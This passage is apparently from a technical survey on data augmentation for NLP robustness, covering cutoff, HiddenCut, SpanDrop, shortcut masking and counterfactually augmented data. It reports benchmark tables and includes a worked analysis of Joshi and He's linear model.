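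The closest recent test of the idea, *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026), changed the pre-training data. GPT-2 Small, trained on 100 million tokens of web text, preferred the grammatical sentence to the ungrammatical one less than half the time on nine constructions. For each construction, Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a new model after replacing 1% of the text with generated documents that included about 3,000 sentences with that construction. Accuracy rose on eight of the nine, although two of those stayed below 50%. The same amount of generated text without the target construction gave no such benefit.

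On one construction with reflexive pronouns such as "himself", accuracy rose from 37.2% to 78.9%, and about 30 sentences were enough to reach 72.3%. Llama 3 70B, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text, scored 49.6%. The smaller model was able to learn this construction but had lacked examples of it. Accuracy on another reflexive construction did not improve with any number of sentences that Renduchintala and Bhatia tried. They suspect that a misleading noun close to the pronoun makes it harder to learn.

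## What does a model learn when part of the input is hidden or deleted?

Adding inverted sentences works only against a weakness that someone has already found. Hiding part of each training input is more general. Suppose a film review contains several signs that its writer liked the film. A model can learn to label it from the word "great" alone and ignore the rest. If the training program hides "great" in some copies of the review, called partial views, the model has to use the other signs. Making partial views doesn't require a parser, a translation system or knowledge of which shortcut the model uses, but the method assumes that the remaining text still supports the same label.

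### Cutoff

*A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Data Augmentation Approach for Natural Language Understanding* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called cutoff. Before a text of *L* words enters a model, each word becomes a vector of *d* numbers, or features, so the text is a table with *L* rows and *d* columns. Cutoff sets part of this table to zero. Token cutoff zeroes whole rows, which removes the chosen words and the numbers that mark their positions. Feature cutoff zeroes whole columns, so every word loses the same features. Span cutoff zeroes a run of neighbouring rows that starts at a random point and covers a fixed fraction of the text.

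Dropout also sets numbers to zero, but it picks them individually. A text of ten words with 768 features each has 7,680 numbers. Dropout at a rate of 10% zeroes about 768 of them, scattered across all ten words, so every word keeps about 90% of its features and remains easy to recognise. Token cutoff at the same rate zeroes all 768 features of a single word, so the model has to process the text without that word.

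Shen and colleagues give the example of a review that praises actors with "so much charisma" that you'd be happy to hear them reading the phone book. The review is still clearly positive if either "so much charisma" or "reading the phone book" is removed. The table gives scores for RoBERTa-large on GLUE's development data, with back-translation for comparison. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

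| Task | Ordinary | Back-translation | Token cutoff | Feature cutoff | Span cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| QNLI | 94.7 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Quora question pairs | 92.2 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| CoLA | 68.0 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| RTE | 86.6 | 91.7 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

Across eight GLUE tasks, span cutoff averaged 90.3, against 90.1 for back-translation, 90.0 for SMART, 89.8 for FreeLB and 89.2 for ALUM. These differences are too small to rank the methods, especially as Shen and colleagues chose cutoff's loss weights from 16 combinations on validation data, apparently the same development sets used for these scores. Cutoff's main advantage is that it needs less computation, because it chooses what to hide at random instead of searching for a harmful perturbation. Shen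 and colleagues count one extra forward pass and no extra backward pass, although the single backward pass takes longer because it also covers the altered copies.

On MNLI, token cutoff worked best when removing 15% of the words, feature cutoff when removing 20% of the features, and span cutoff when removing 10% of the text. The benefit shrank when cutoff removed much more, probably because the remaining text no longer supported the label.

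These scores are all in-distribution. In *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025) tested transfer on a small scale with a simpler method, which replaces random words with a mask token and uses no consistency loss. They trained models to identify the language of each word in mixed Spanish-English texts, then tested them on mixed Nepali-English texts. Masking 10% of the words raised multilingual BERT's F1 score by 0.1 points on Spanish-English and from 73.9% to 75.9% on Nepali-English, but masking half of the words lowered the Nepali-English score to 67.7%. On Nepali-English, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, gained up to 3.0 points, while Qwen2.5-0.5B gained at most half a point.

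Hiding words also regularises training by slowing memorisation. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model from scratch with repeated passes over the same 75 million tokens of web text. Without augmentation, its loss on new text reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes and then rose. When 15% of the input tokens were masked, the minimum came after 28 passes and was lower, at 3.910. Replacing the same share with random tokens lowered the minimum further, to 3.841. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong word is harder to handle than a mask because the model must first detect that it is wrong.

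### The Jensen–Shannon consistency loss

Cutoff trains on *N* altered copies of each text with the original label and adds a consistency loss, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. It compares the prediction for the original, *p*₀, and the predictions for the copies, *p*₁ to *p*_N, with the average of them all:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}p_i$$

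Suppose a model gives the whole phone-book review a probability of 0.9 for positive and 0.1 for negative, and gives a copy with a missing span 0.5 for each. The average prediction is (0.7, 0.3). The KL divergence from this average is 0.116 for the original and 0.087 for the copy, so the JS divergence, which is their mean, is 0.102. The label loss is 0.105 for the original and 0.693 for the copy. With a weight of one for every term, the total loss is 0.900, most of it from the copy's label loss. The JS term would also shrink if the model became less sure about the whole review, because it depends only on how much the two predictions differ, regardless of which is better.

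The JS term adds little to classification. RoBERTa-base scored 87.6% on MNLI with ordinary training, 88.21% with span cutoff and no JS term, and 88.36% with the best weight for the JS term. The gain from adding the term equals about 15 of the 9,815 development pairs. With a weight of 3, accuracy fell to 88.12%, lower than without the term. The term helped more in German-to-English translation, where it raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 36.7 to 37.6, compared with 34.4 for ordinary training.

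Shen and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem about learning from two views. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the answers that a model gives from two views of the same example, then

$$P(h_1\neq h_2)\ \ge\ \max\{P(h_1\text{ is wrong}),\,P(h_2\text{ is wrong})\}$$

so a model whose answers rarely disagree must rarely be wrong. The theorem holds only if the two views are independent of each other once the label is known, and if the answers are not trivial. A model that calls every review positive never disagrees with itself and is wrong half the time. Independence matters because it makes errors visible: a misleading word in one view has no counterpart in the other, so the answers differ.

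Partial views of one sentence are far from independent, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs overlap. Two copies that each lose 10% of a text share at least 80% of it. If a review calls a film "a great disappointment" and both copies keep "great" but lose "disappointment", a model that relies on "great" will make the same mistake on both. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for cutoff, and the support for the method comes from its empirical results.

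### HiddenCut: hiding spans inside the network

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue in *HiddenCut* that dropout hides too little, because a model can infer the missing numbers from neighbouring words, and that cutoff can hide too much, because it removes clues from the input entirely. HiddenCut keeps the whole input and zeroes a span of word vectors after every layer of the network. After the first layer, the other words' vectors already contain some of the zeroed words' information.

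It also chooses the spans less randomly. In each layer, every word draws information from the others in proportion to a set of attention weights. RoBERTa computes several such sets in parallel, one for each of its *P* attention heads. HiddenCut adds up the attention that word *i* receives from all words *k* and averages over the heads *j*:

$$a_i=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{L}A^{(j)}_{ki}$$

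The program then picks a starting word at random from the 40% of words with the highest attention scores and zeroes a span covering 10% of the text. In a text of 20 words, it picks one of the eight highest-scoring words and hides it together with the next word. The program chooses separately for each layer and changes its choices as training goes on, so as to hide the words the model currently relies on most. Training otherwise follows cutoff, with label losses for the copies and a JS term.

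On GLUE, HiddenCut raised RoBERTa-base's average from 86.3 to 87.8, compared with 87.3 for span cutoff and 86.8 for ALUM. Chen, Shen and colleagues then tested the same models, without further training, on five test sets designed to be difficult. They used models fine-tuned on SST-2 for the film reviews, on Quora pairs for PAWS and on MNLI for the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the Adversarial NLI examples come from the first round.

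| Test set | Guessing | RoBERTa-base | Span cutoff | HiddenCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb contrast set | 50 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.8 |
| IMDb reviews that crowdworkers edited | 50 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| HANS | 50 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 71.2 |
| PAWS, Quora part | 50 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 41.5 |
| Adversarial NLI | 33 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 32.8 |

HiddenCut scored highest on every set, but two of these results are weak evidence of robustness. On Adversarial NLI, all three models did slightly worse than guessing, and HiddenCut's lead of 1.6 points is 16 of 1,000 examples, about the size of the sampling error. On PAWS, all three scored well below the 50% expected by chance, so the HiddenCut model still judges most pairs with the same words to be paraphrases. Its 71.2% on HANS is above chance, but if it accepts nearly all the entailed pairs, it gets only about 42% of the others right. The published figures also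 omit the spread between random seeds.

The film reviews are the best evidence for HiddenCut, which removed about a fifth of RoBERTa's errors on the contrast set. This is a little surprising, since the edits in these reviews reverse the sentiment and HiddenCut trains a model to keep its answer when part of the input is hidden. Chen, Shen and colleagues suggest that hiding the most prominent words makes a model rely more on the words around them. In one of their two examples, RoBERTa predicted positive for both "8 stars out of 10" and "8 stars out of 20", while the HiddenCut model changed its answer to negative for the second. In the other, the HiddenCut model changed its answer when "more and more intriguing" became "only slightly more intriguing". This explanation would account for the gain, but two chosen examples can't establish it.

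Span cutoff, by contrast, gained less than one point on each of the five sets. Hiding random parts of the input barely reduced reliance on the word-overlap shortcut. Chen, Shen and colleagues did not test ALUM on the five difficult sets, so it is unknown whether HiddenCut protects better than adversarial training outside GLUE.

Hiding spans seems to matter more than using attention to choose them. With random spans, HiddenCut raised accuracy from 94.8% to 95.4% on SST-2 and from 92.8% to 93.5% on QNLI. Choosing spans by attention raised it to 95.8% and 93.7%. Choosing only among the least attended words gave 94.6% and 93.4%, so hiding unimportant words didn't help on SST-2. Chen, Shen and colleagues ran this comparison only on in-distribution data, so it can't show whether choosing by attention accounts for the gains on edited reviews.

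In a later test, two other parts of HiddenCut's design, its spans and its JS term, made no difference to the average score. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on four GLUE tasks with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small number of added parameters. The average was 90.6 without HiddenCut and 91.4 with it, whether it zeroed spans or scattered single numbers, although spans are central to the original argument for the method. They then combined the scattered version with a similar method that hides words from the attention calculation. This combination averaged 91.8 with or without a JS term, and 92.0 with a KL penalty in both directions. Hiding parts of the input as well brought no consistent gain. Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect that LoRA has too few trainable parameters to cope with the loss of whole spans,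 so spans may still be better in full fine-tuning.

### SpanDrop: deleting spans from long texts

In a long text, the answer to a question may depend on two sentences out of fifty. A model with few training examples can easily link the answer to one of the other 48. *SPANDROP* (Qi, Wang and Huang, 2022) proposes dividing such a text into spans (words, phrases or sentences), deleting each at random with probability *p*, and joining the rest in their original order. Unlike cutoff and masking, this leaves no gap where the deleted words were, so the result looks like an ordinary, shorter text.

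If the answer depends on *m* spans, a copy keeps all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, regardless of the text's length. With *p* = 0.1 and *m* = 10, this probability is 0.9^10, or 34.9%, so almost two-thirds of the copies lose at least one needed span.

Qi and colleagues' second version, Beta-SpanDrop, makes such losses rarer. It draws a new deletion rate π for each copy from a beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers between zero and one. The average rate is still 10%, but many copies lose almost nothing and a few lose a lot. With the setting that Qi and colleagues use, the density of π is 9(1 − π)^8, and a copy with rate π keeps all ten facts with probability (1 − π)^10. Averaging over π gives

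$$\int_0^1 9(1-\pi)^{8}\,(1-\pi)^{10}\,d\pi=\frac{9}{19}\approx 47.4\%$$

For *m* facts, the result is 9/(*m* + 9). The table shows how the two versions compare at *p* = 0.1.

| Needed spans | SpanDrop keeps all | Beta-SpanDrop keeps all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 47.4% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 8.3% |

For questions that depend on one or two sentences, the two versions are almost equally safe. The last row also gives the chance that a text of 100 spans survives whole. The model regularly sees full-length texts with Beta-SpanDrop, but almost never with plain SpanDrop.

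Qi and colleagues studied both versions on an artificial task. A small model reads 300 letters and decides whether they contain an animal's name, such as "cat", with its letters in order but not necessarily adjacent. With 200 training examples, deletion matched ordinary training on 5 to 20 times as many. Protecting the letters of the name from deletion roughly doubled this efficiency. With plenty of training data, plain SpanDrop did worse than ordinary training, while Beta-SpanDrop still helped. Plain SpanDrop at *p* = 0.1 shortens the 300 letters to about 270, and the model did best on test texts of about that length and quickly got worse on longer ones.

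The same task shows why closing the gap can matter. In one experiment, the three letters of the name always stood at positions 10, 110 and 210 in the training texts but could be anywhere in the test texts. The ordinary model learned the positions and did badly on the test. A model trained with masking also did badly, since masking some letters leaves the others where they were. Both versions of SpanDrop reduced the error substantially. At *p* = 0.1, deletion removes about 21 of the 209 letters before position 210, so the last letter of the name moves to around position 189. Its exact position varies slightly from copy to copy, so a model can no longer rely on fixed positions. In a milder version, with the name somewhere in the first 100 letters, Beta-SpanDrop again did better than masking, and it also beat plain deletion.

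This out-of-distribution gain is clear, but it was measured on strings of unrelated letters. On real text, Qi and colleagues measured only in-distribution scores, fine-tuning ELECTRA-base on SQuAD, HotpotQA, MultiRC and DocRED. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, MultiRC's multiple-choice questions depend on several sentences, and DocRED asks for relations between the people, places and things in a document. The table gives exact match for MultiRC and SQuAD and F1 for HotpotQA and DocRED.

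| Dataset | Ordinary | SpanDrop | Beta-SpanDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (answer and evidence) | 66.2 | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| MultiRC, development set | 40.1 | 42.3 | 44.8 |
| MultiRC, test set | 39.1 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| DocRED (relations) | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.1 |
| SQuAD | 86.6 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

The gains are under one point except on MultiRC, whose training set of 5,131 questions is by far the smallest. There, the gain was 4.7 points on the development set but only 2.0 on the test set. Qi and colleagues suggest that deletion helps less on real text because the sentences around the evidence are related to it, unlike the random letters.

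These results also depend on knowing where the evidence is. In HotpotQA, MultiRC and DocRED, annotators marked the sentences that support each answer, and Qi and colleagues never deleted those sentences. On SQuAD, which has no such marks, they protected every span that shares two consecutive words with the question. Most datasets don't mark the evidence. A developer who deleted 10% of the sentences without knowing which ones held evidence would lose at least one of two needed facts in 19% of the copies, and the letter task suggests that this would reduce the benefit.

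### When hiding words changes the answer

Every method so far gives a partial view the label of the original. This is wrong whenever the label depends on the hidden text. Hiding "not" in "the film is not good" leaves a positive text with a negative label. Token cutoff at 15% does this to about one copy in seven. The label loss then trains the model to treat "good" as a sign of a bad review, and the consistency loss trains it to ignore "not". Wang, Chen and colleagues name negation and emotional words as cases in which hiding can produce a wrong label. In NLI, "Two men are playing chess in a park" entails "Two men are in a park", but not if "in a park" is hidden from the premise.

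How often this happens depends on the task. In CoLA, removing a verb can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable, as Chen, Shen and colleagues point out. Yet span cutoff raised RoBERTa-large's score on CoLA from 68.0 to 71.5, one of its largest gains. The zeroed words leave a visible gap, so perhaps the model learns to ignore it and judge the rest of the sentence. On part-of-speech tagging, however, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as they masked more words. They attribute this to the large number of labels (17). Another likely reason is that a masked word's neighbours usually share its language but not its part of speech, so they can substitute for it in language identification but not in tagging.

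Deleting text is riskiest in question answering, because a single sentence often contains the whole answer. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Saha et al., 2022) tests what models do when that sentence is deleted. In one story, a kitten named Cotton "wasn't alone in her little home above the barn". XLNet, a model of the same generation as RoBERTa, correctly answered "no" when asked whether Cotton lived alone, but it gave the same answer after the researchers deleted that sentence. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet kept their original answer in about half of such cases.

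A consistency loss would reward this behaviour. Chaturvedi and colleagues instead trained the models on texts without the key sentence, with "unknown" as the correct answer. The share of cases in which the models kept the old answer fell from about 50% to about 6%. Deletion was useful here as a label-changing augmentation, but its benefit was narrow. When the researchers rewrote the key sentence to contradict the old answer, accuracy dropped by about 20 points, and training with deleted sentences did not reduce this drop.

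Even without a consistency loss, models often keep their answer when most of the input is gone. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the prediction stayed the same. In SNLI and SQuAD, this could reduce a hypothesis or a question to a handful of words that no longer made sense, with little or no drop in the model's confidence. An unchanged prediction on partial input is therefore a sign of robustness only if the remaining text still justifies the answer.

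Masking loses no information if the training example also includes the original text. Zhuang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction*, fine-tuned generative models on general instructions. Each training example contained the full text followed by a copy in which 10% of the tokens in the answer were masked. They tested the models on questions about 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, across five positions of that document.

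| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.1 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.6 | 37.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.5 | 59.1 |

Since the copies double the length of the input, Zhuang and colleagues gave ordinary fine-tuning twice as many passes over the data in the Llama-3-8B comparison. They attribute the gains to masked tokens attracting little attention, so that the model learns to concentrate on fewer words. A simpler explanation may be that the intact text comes first, so a model can fill each gap by looking back for the missing word, which is good practice for finding an answer among 20 documents. The gain was much smaller for the strongest model, and the method is sensitive to the amount of masking. In a separate comparison, accuracy rose from 72% to 81% when 10% of the tokens were masked but fell to 71% at 15%.

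### Hiding the suspected shortcut

Hiding parts of the input at random removes both shortcuts and real evidence. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to hide only the shortcuts. Their method, divergence-based regularisation (DBR), has four steps.

1. Fine-tune BERT-base in the ordinary way.
2. For each training example, find the three words that contribute most to the prediction. The program does this by adding up gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the real one.
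3. Train a small classifier on those three words alone. The more confident it is about an example, the more likely the program is to mask the three words in that example.
4. Train a new BERT on the original examples, with a JS penalty for predicting something different on the masked versions.

Unlike cutoff, this method computes no label loss on the masked copies. The table compares the resulting model with ordinary BERT, in per cent. MNLI-hard leaves out the pairs that a model can label from the hypothesis alone. In FEVER, the model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, and the Symmetric sets contain altered pairs on which the model's usual shortcuts fail.

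| Training data | Test set | Ordinary BERT | Divergence-based regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI, new genres | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| MNLI | HANS | 62.4 | 68.6 |
| MNLI | MNLI-hard | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| FEVER | FEVER | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| FEVER | Symmetric, version 2 | 63.1 | 66.4 |
| Quora pairs | Quora pairs | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| Quora pairs | PAWS | 33.5 | 41.8 |

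The gain of 6.2 points on HANS is larger than HiddenCut's 3.4 and span cutoff's 0.6, though those figures are for RoBERTa, which started from a higher score. Masking single words can weaken a shortcut that depends on the overlap between two sentences. If the program masks a word in the hypothesis, the overlap is no longer complete, and the penalty then trains BERT to treat full and partial overlap more alike.

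Five other methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts, most of which give less weight to easy examples, scored between 68.1% and 68.7% on HANS. Divergence-based regularisation scored about the same without losing accuracy on MNLI, whereas four of those five lost about three points or more. On PAWS, two of the reweighting methods reached about 57%, while masking left BERT below chance. However, those two methods lost four to six points on ordinary Quora pairs, compared with only 0.3 points for masking.

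The weak point is the second step, which finds important words that aren't necessarily spurious. Among the words it selected in MNLI, "not", "no" and "never" had the strongest links to contradiction. Negation is a shortcut in MNLI because workers often used it to write contradictions, but it is also a genuine reason why one sentence contradicts another. The third step can't separate shortcuts from genuine evidence, since a classifier can be just as confident about a word like "excellent" that does determine the label. It does limit the damage by leaving many examples unchanged. When Li, Tang and colleagues instead masked the three words in every example, accuracy on the first Symmetric set was 55.1%, the same as ordinary BERT's, and the gain on HANS shrank from 6.2 to 5.0 points.

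## Why do minimal edits that flip the label sometimes hurt?

Counterfactual augmentation relies on human editors, who can usually tell real evidence from a shortcut, whereas a program that masks influential words cannot. An editor changes a training example just enough to make a different label correct, and the model trains on both versions. If an editor turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one, the word "horror" appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts either, while the words the editor changed still do. The subject-object swaps that Min and colleagues generated target one known shortcut, but minimal edits should weaken any shortcut the editor leaves in the text, even one that nobody has noticed.

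### The first results

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers $0.65 per edit to revise IMDb reviews and SNLI pairs. Workers reversed each review's sentiment without making unnecessary changes. For each SNLI pair, they produced four edited versions by changing the label to each of the two alternatives, once by editing only the premise and once by editing only the hypothesis. In one example, the premise mentions a lady with a baby and four other children, and the hypothesis "The lady has three children" contradicts it. Replacing "three" with "many" changes the label to entailment.

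Three of the five versions of each pair share the same hypothesis but have different labels, so the label is much harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. An LSTM given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on the same number of original and edited pairs. Always predicting the most common label would score 34.7%.

The table compares BERT models trained on equal numbers of examples, 3,400 for sentiment and 8,300 for NLI. Scores are accuracy in per cent.

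| Task | Test set | Original examples only | Original and edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDb | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentiment | Edited IMDb reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Sentiment | Twitter | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Sentiment | Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |
| NLI | SNLI | 77.8 | 73.5 |
| NLI | SNLI with edited premises | 44.6 | 64.6 |
| NLI | SNLI with edited hypotheses | 66.1 | 69.6 |

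In sentiment analysis, training with the edited reviews lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points on ordinary IMDb reviews but raised it by about four points on each of the three other sources. Across five types of model and these three sources, accuracy rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, which is good evidence that the edits help on unfamiliar text. There was no such loss on IMDb when the edited reviews were added to a larger set of 19,000 originals. Accuracy stayed at 93.2% on ordinary reviews and rose from 88.3% to 93.9% on edited ones.

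The NLI results are harder to interpret because the same workers, following the same instructions, produced both the edited training pairs and the edited test pairs. BERT gained 20 points on edited premises, but as with inoculation, the gain could reflect familiarity with this kind of example. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton did not test their NLI models on data from another source.

### No gain on unfamiliar NLI data

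Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that test with MNLI. They trained RoBERTa-base 20 times each on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MNLI, but no more than adding the same number of ordinary pairs did. Editing an example takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, so Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

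They suggest that the edited collection is less varied because each edited pair repeats most of its original. The edited collection contains 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample and 21,500 in the originals alone.

On most challenge sets, the edited and ordinary data gave similar results. The exception was a stress test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a strong negation but leaves the correct label unchanged. Models trained on the 1,700 originals plus the edits did worse on this test than models trained on the originals alone.

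One possible reason edits help with sentiment and not with inference is that reversing a whole review requires changing nearly every opinion in it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained models on reviews with the edited words removed and tested them on ordinary reviews. None scored much above 60%, and BERT scored 49.2%, so the workers seem to have changed most of the real evidence. In NLI, changing one word is often enough to flip the label, and the rest of the evidence stays the same.

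### How real evidence comes to look spurious

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that this unedited evidence is the problem. In their example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children near her are eating something. Replacing "eating" with "drinking" turns entailment into contradiction. The word "two" appears in both versions with opposite labels, so a model can learn to ignore numbers, just as it should learn to ignore "horror" in a review. It may then miss the contradiction when a hypothesis mentions three children.

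Their linear model makes the argument exact. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has robust features, whose relation to the label never changes, and spurious features, whose relation can change at test time:

$$x_r=y\mu_r+\text{noise},\qquad x_s=y\mu_s+\text{noise}$$

The noise is independent with variance one. Let both mean vectors have length one, which makes the two groups of features equally informative in training. With unlimited data, least-squares regression on features with a combined mean vector μ gives the weights

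$$\hat w=\frac{\mu}{1+\|\mu\|^2}$$

The weights then depend on what the editor changes.

1. Without augmentation, the model uses all the features. The squared length of μ is 2, so the weights are μ_r/3 and μ_s/3.
2. A fully robust model uses only the robust features, with weights μ_r/2.
3. A complete edit moves every robust feature to the mean of the opposite class and flips the label. The spurious features stay put, so they occur equally often with both labels and their weight falls to zero. Training on these edits produces the fully robust model.
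4. An incomplete edit moves only some of the robust features. Let μ₁ be the part of μ_r that belongs to them and *a* its squared length, so the unedited robust features have squared length 1 − *a*. These also occur equally often with both labels and lose all their weight. The remaining weights are μ₁/(1 + *a*).

Joshi and He define a model's error as the average squared difference between its predictions and those of the fully robust model, on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. The unaugmented model gives the robust features a weight that is too low by 1/6 and the spurious ones a weight that is too high by 1/3. The weighted sums of these features have mean squares of 2 and 1, so the error is

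$$\left(\tfrac16\right)^2\cdot 2+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2\cdot 1=\tfrac16$$

For incomplete edits, let *u*₁ be the sum of the edited robust features weighted by their means, and *u*₂ the same sum for the unedited ones. The error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{u_2}{2}-\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}\,u_1\right)^2\right]=\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

This uses three averages: *a* + *a*² for *u*₁², (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² for *u*₂², and *a*(1 − *a*) for the product *u*₁*u*₂. If the edits cover a small part of the evidence (*a* = 0.2), the error is 1/3, twice as high as without augmentation. With *a* = 0.9, it is 0.026, about a sixth of the unaugmented error. The errors with and without augmentation are equal at *a* = 0.5.

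The appendix to Joshi and He's paper mistakenly gives a break-even point of 0.767 instead. The proof sets the average of *u*₁*u*₂ to zero, as if edited and unedited features were uncorrelated. They are independent given the label, but correlated overall because both depend on it. At *a* = 0.6, the published formula gives an error of 0.275, which implies that the edits hurt, but the correct error is 0.125, and the edits help. Edits that cover less than half of the evidence still hurt, so the paper's main conclusion holds.

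The break-even point also depends on the test data. If the spurious features reverse their relation to the label, as on many challenge sets, the unaugmented model's error rises to 7/18, and incomplete edits help whenever *a* is above 1/8. With *a* = 0.2, the same edits double the error when the spurious features are unrelated to the label, but slightly reduce it when the relation is reversed. This resembles the NLI results, in which accuracy rose on edited premises but not on MNLI, though a linear model with two groups of features can only suggest an explanation.

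### Training on one kind of edit

To look for the same effect in language models, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits into six kinds. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one kind, then tested it on all six kinds. They trained the baseline on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| Training data | Words replaced | Text inserted | Phrases replaced | Quantities changed | Negation changed | Text deleted |
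|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Text inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions to 79.3% but lowered it on negations to 55.0%, 14 points below the accuracy from training on the same amount of unedited data. It also helped with deletions, probably because reversing an insertion pair gives a deletion pair. Training on replaced words lowered accuracy on all five other kinds of edit.

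The evidence for harm is narrower than the first table suggests, because some of the harm depends on the sample. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with several samples of the data, training on replaced words or phrases beat training on unedited data on all six test sets. Only insertions still did harm, with 57.8% accuracy on negations against 66.8% for unedited data. The negation test set has only 80 examples, so the nine-point difference is about seven examples.

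The harm also disappears when the edits are a small part of the training data. In another experiment, edits of a single kind made up 10% of the 7,000 training examples. The model trained with insertions now matched the baseline's 77.3% accuracy on negations. Each of the three kinds of edit raised average accuracy across all edited test pairs by 1.5 to 2 points. The ordinary examples presumably taught the model about evidence that the edits did not change.

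Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, were similarly mixed. Replacing about 7% of the training data with negation edits raised RoBERTa's accuracy on negation tests from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered its accuracy on word-replacement tests from 65.8% to 63.2%. Word-replacement edits, however, improved accuracy on every kind of test.

### Variety, quantity and stronger models

If narrow edits are the problem, more varied ones should help. Joshi and He began with insertions and added one kind of edit at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose as the variety increased. Sen, Samory and colleagues also found that models did better with diverse edits (*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, 2021). They later reported that diverse edits reduce unintended bias in models that detect sexism and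 hate speech (*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, 2022).

Adding more edits of the usual kinds does not have the same effect. Training on edited SNLI data gave better results on MNLI than training on ordinary data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With more examples, ordinary data was better, because each new ordinary pair could bring a new kind of evidence, while workers kept making similar edits. Inserting text, replacing words and replacing phrases account for about 84% of the edited NLI data. Adding more edited BoolQ examples even lowered the F1 score on MultiRC questions.

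Stronger pre-training also reduced the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI when fine-tuned on edited data and 59.7% when fine-tuned on ordinary data, a negligible difference. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa can already learn from the varied but scarce evidence in ordinary examples. If so, newer models may gain even less from such edits, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

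### Edits that strengthen old shortcuts

Workers who have to change a label quickly tend to use the same tricks. The easiest way to create a contradiction is to insert "not" or "no", and one way to create an entailment is to delete whatever the premise doesn't support. In one of the collected edits, a worker turned a neutral hypothesis about a woman washing dishes "in the river while camping" into an entailed one by deleting "while camping". Almost all the remaining words appear in the premise, so the edit supports the word-overlap rule.

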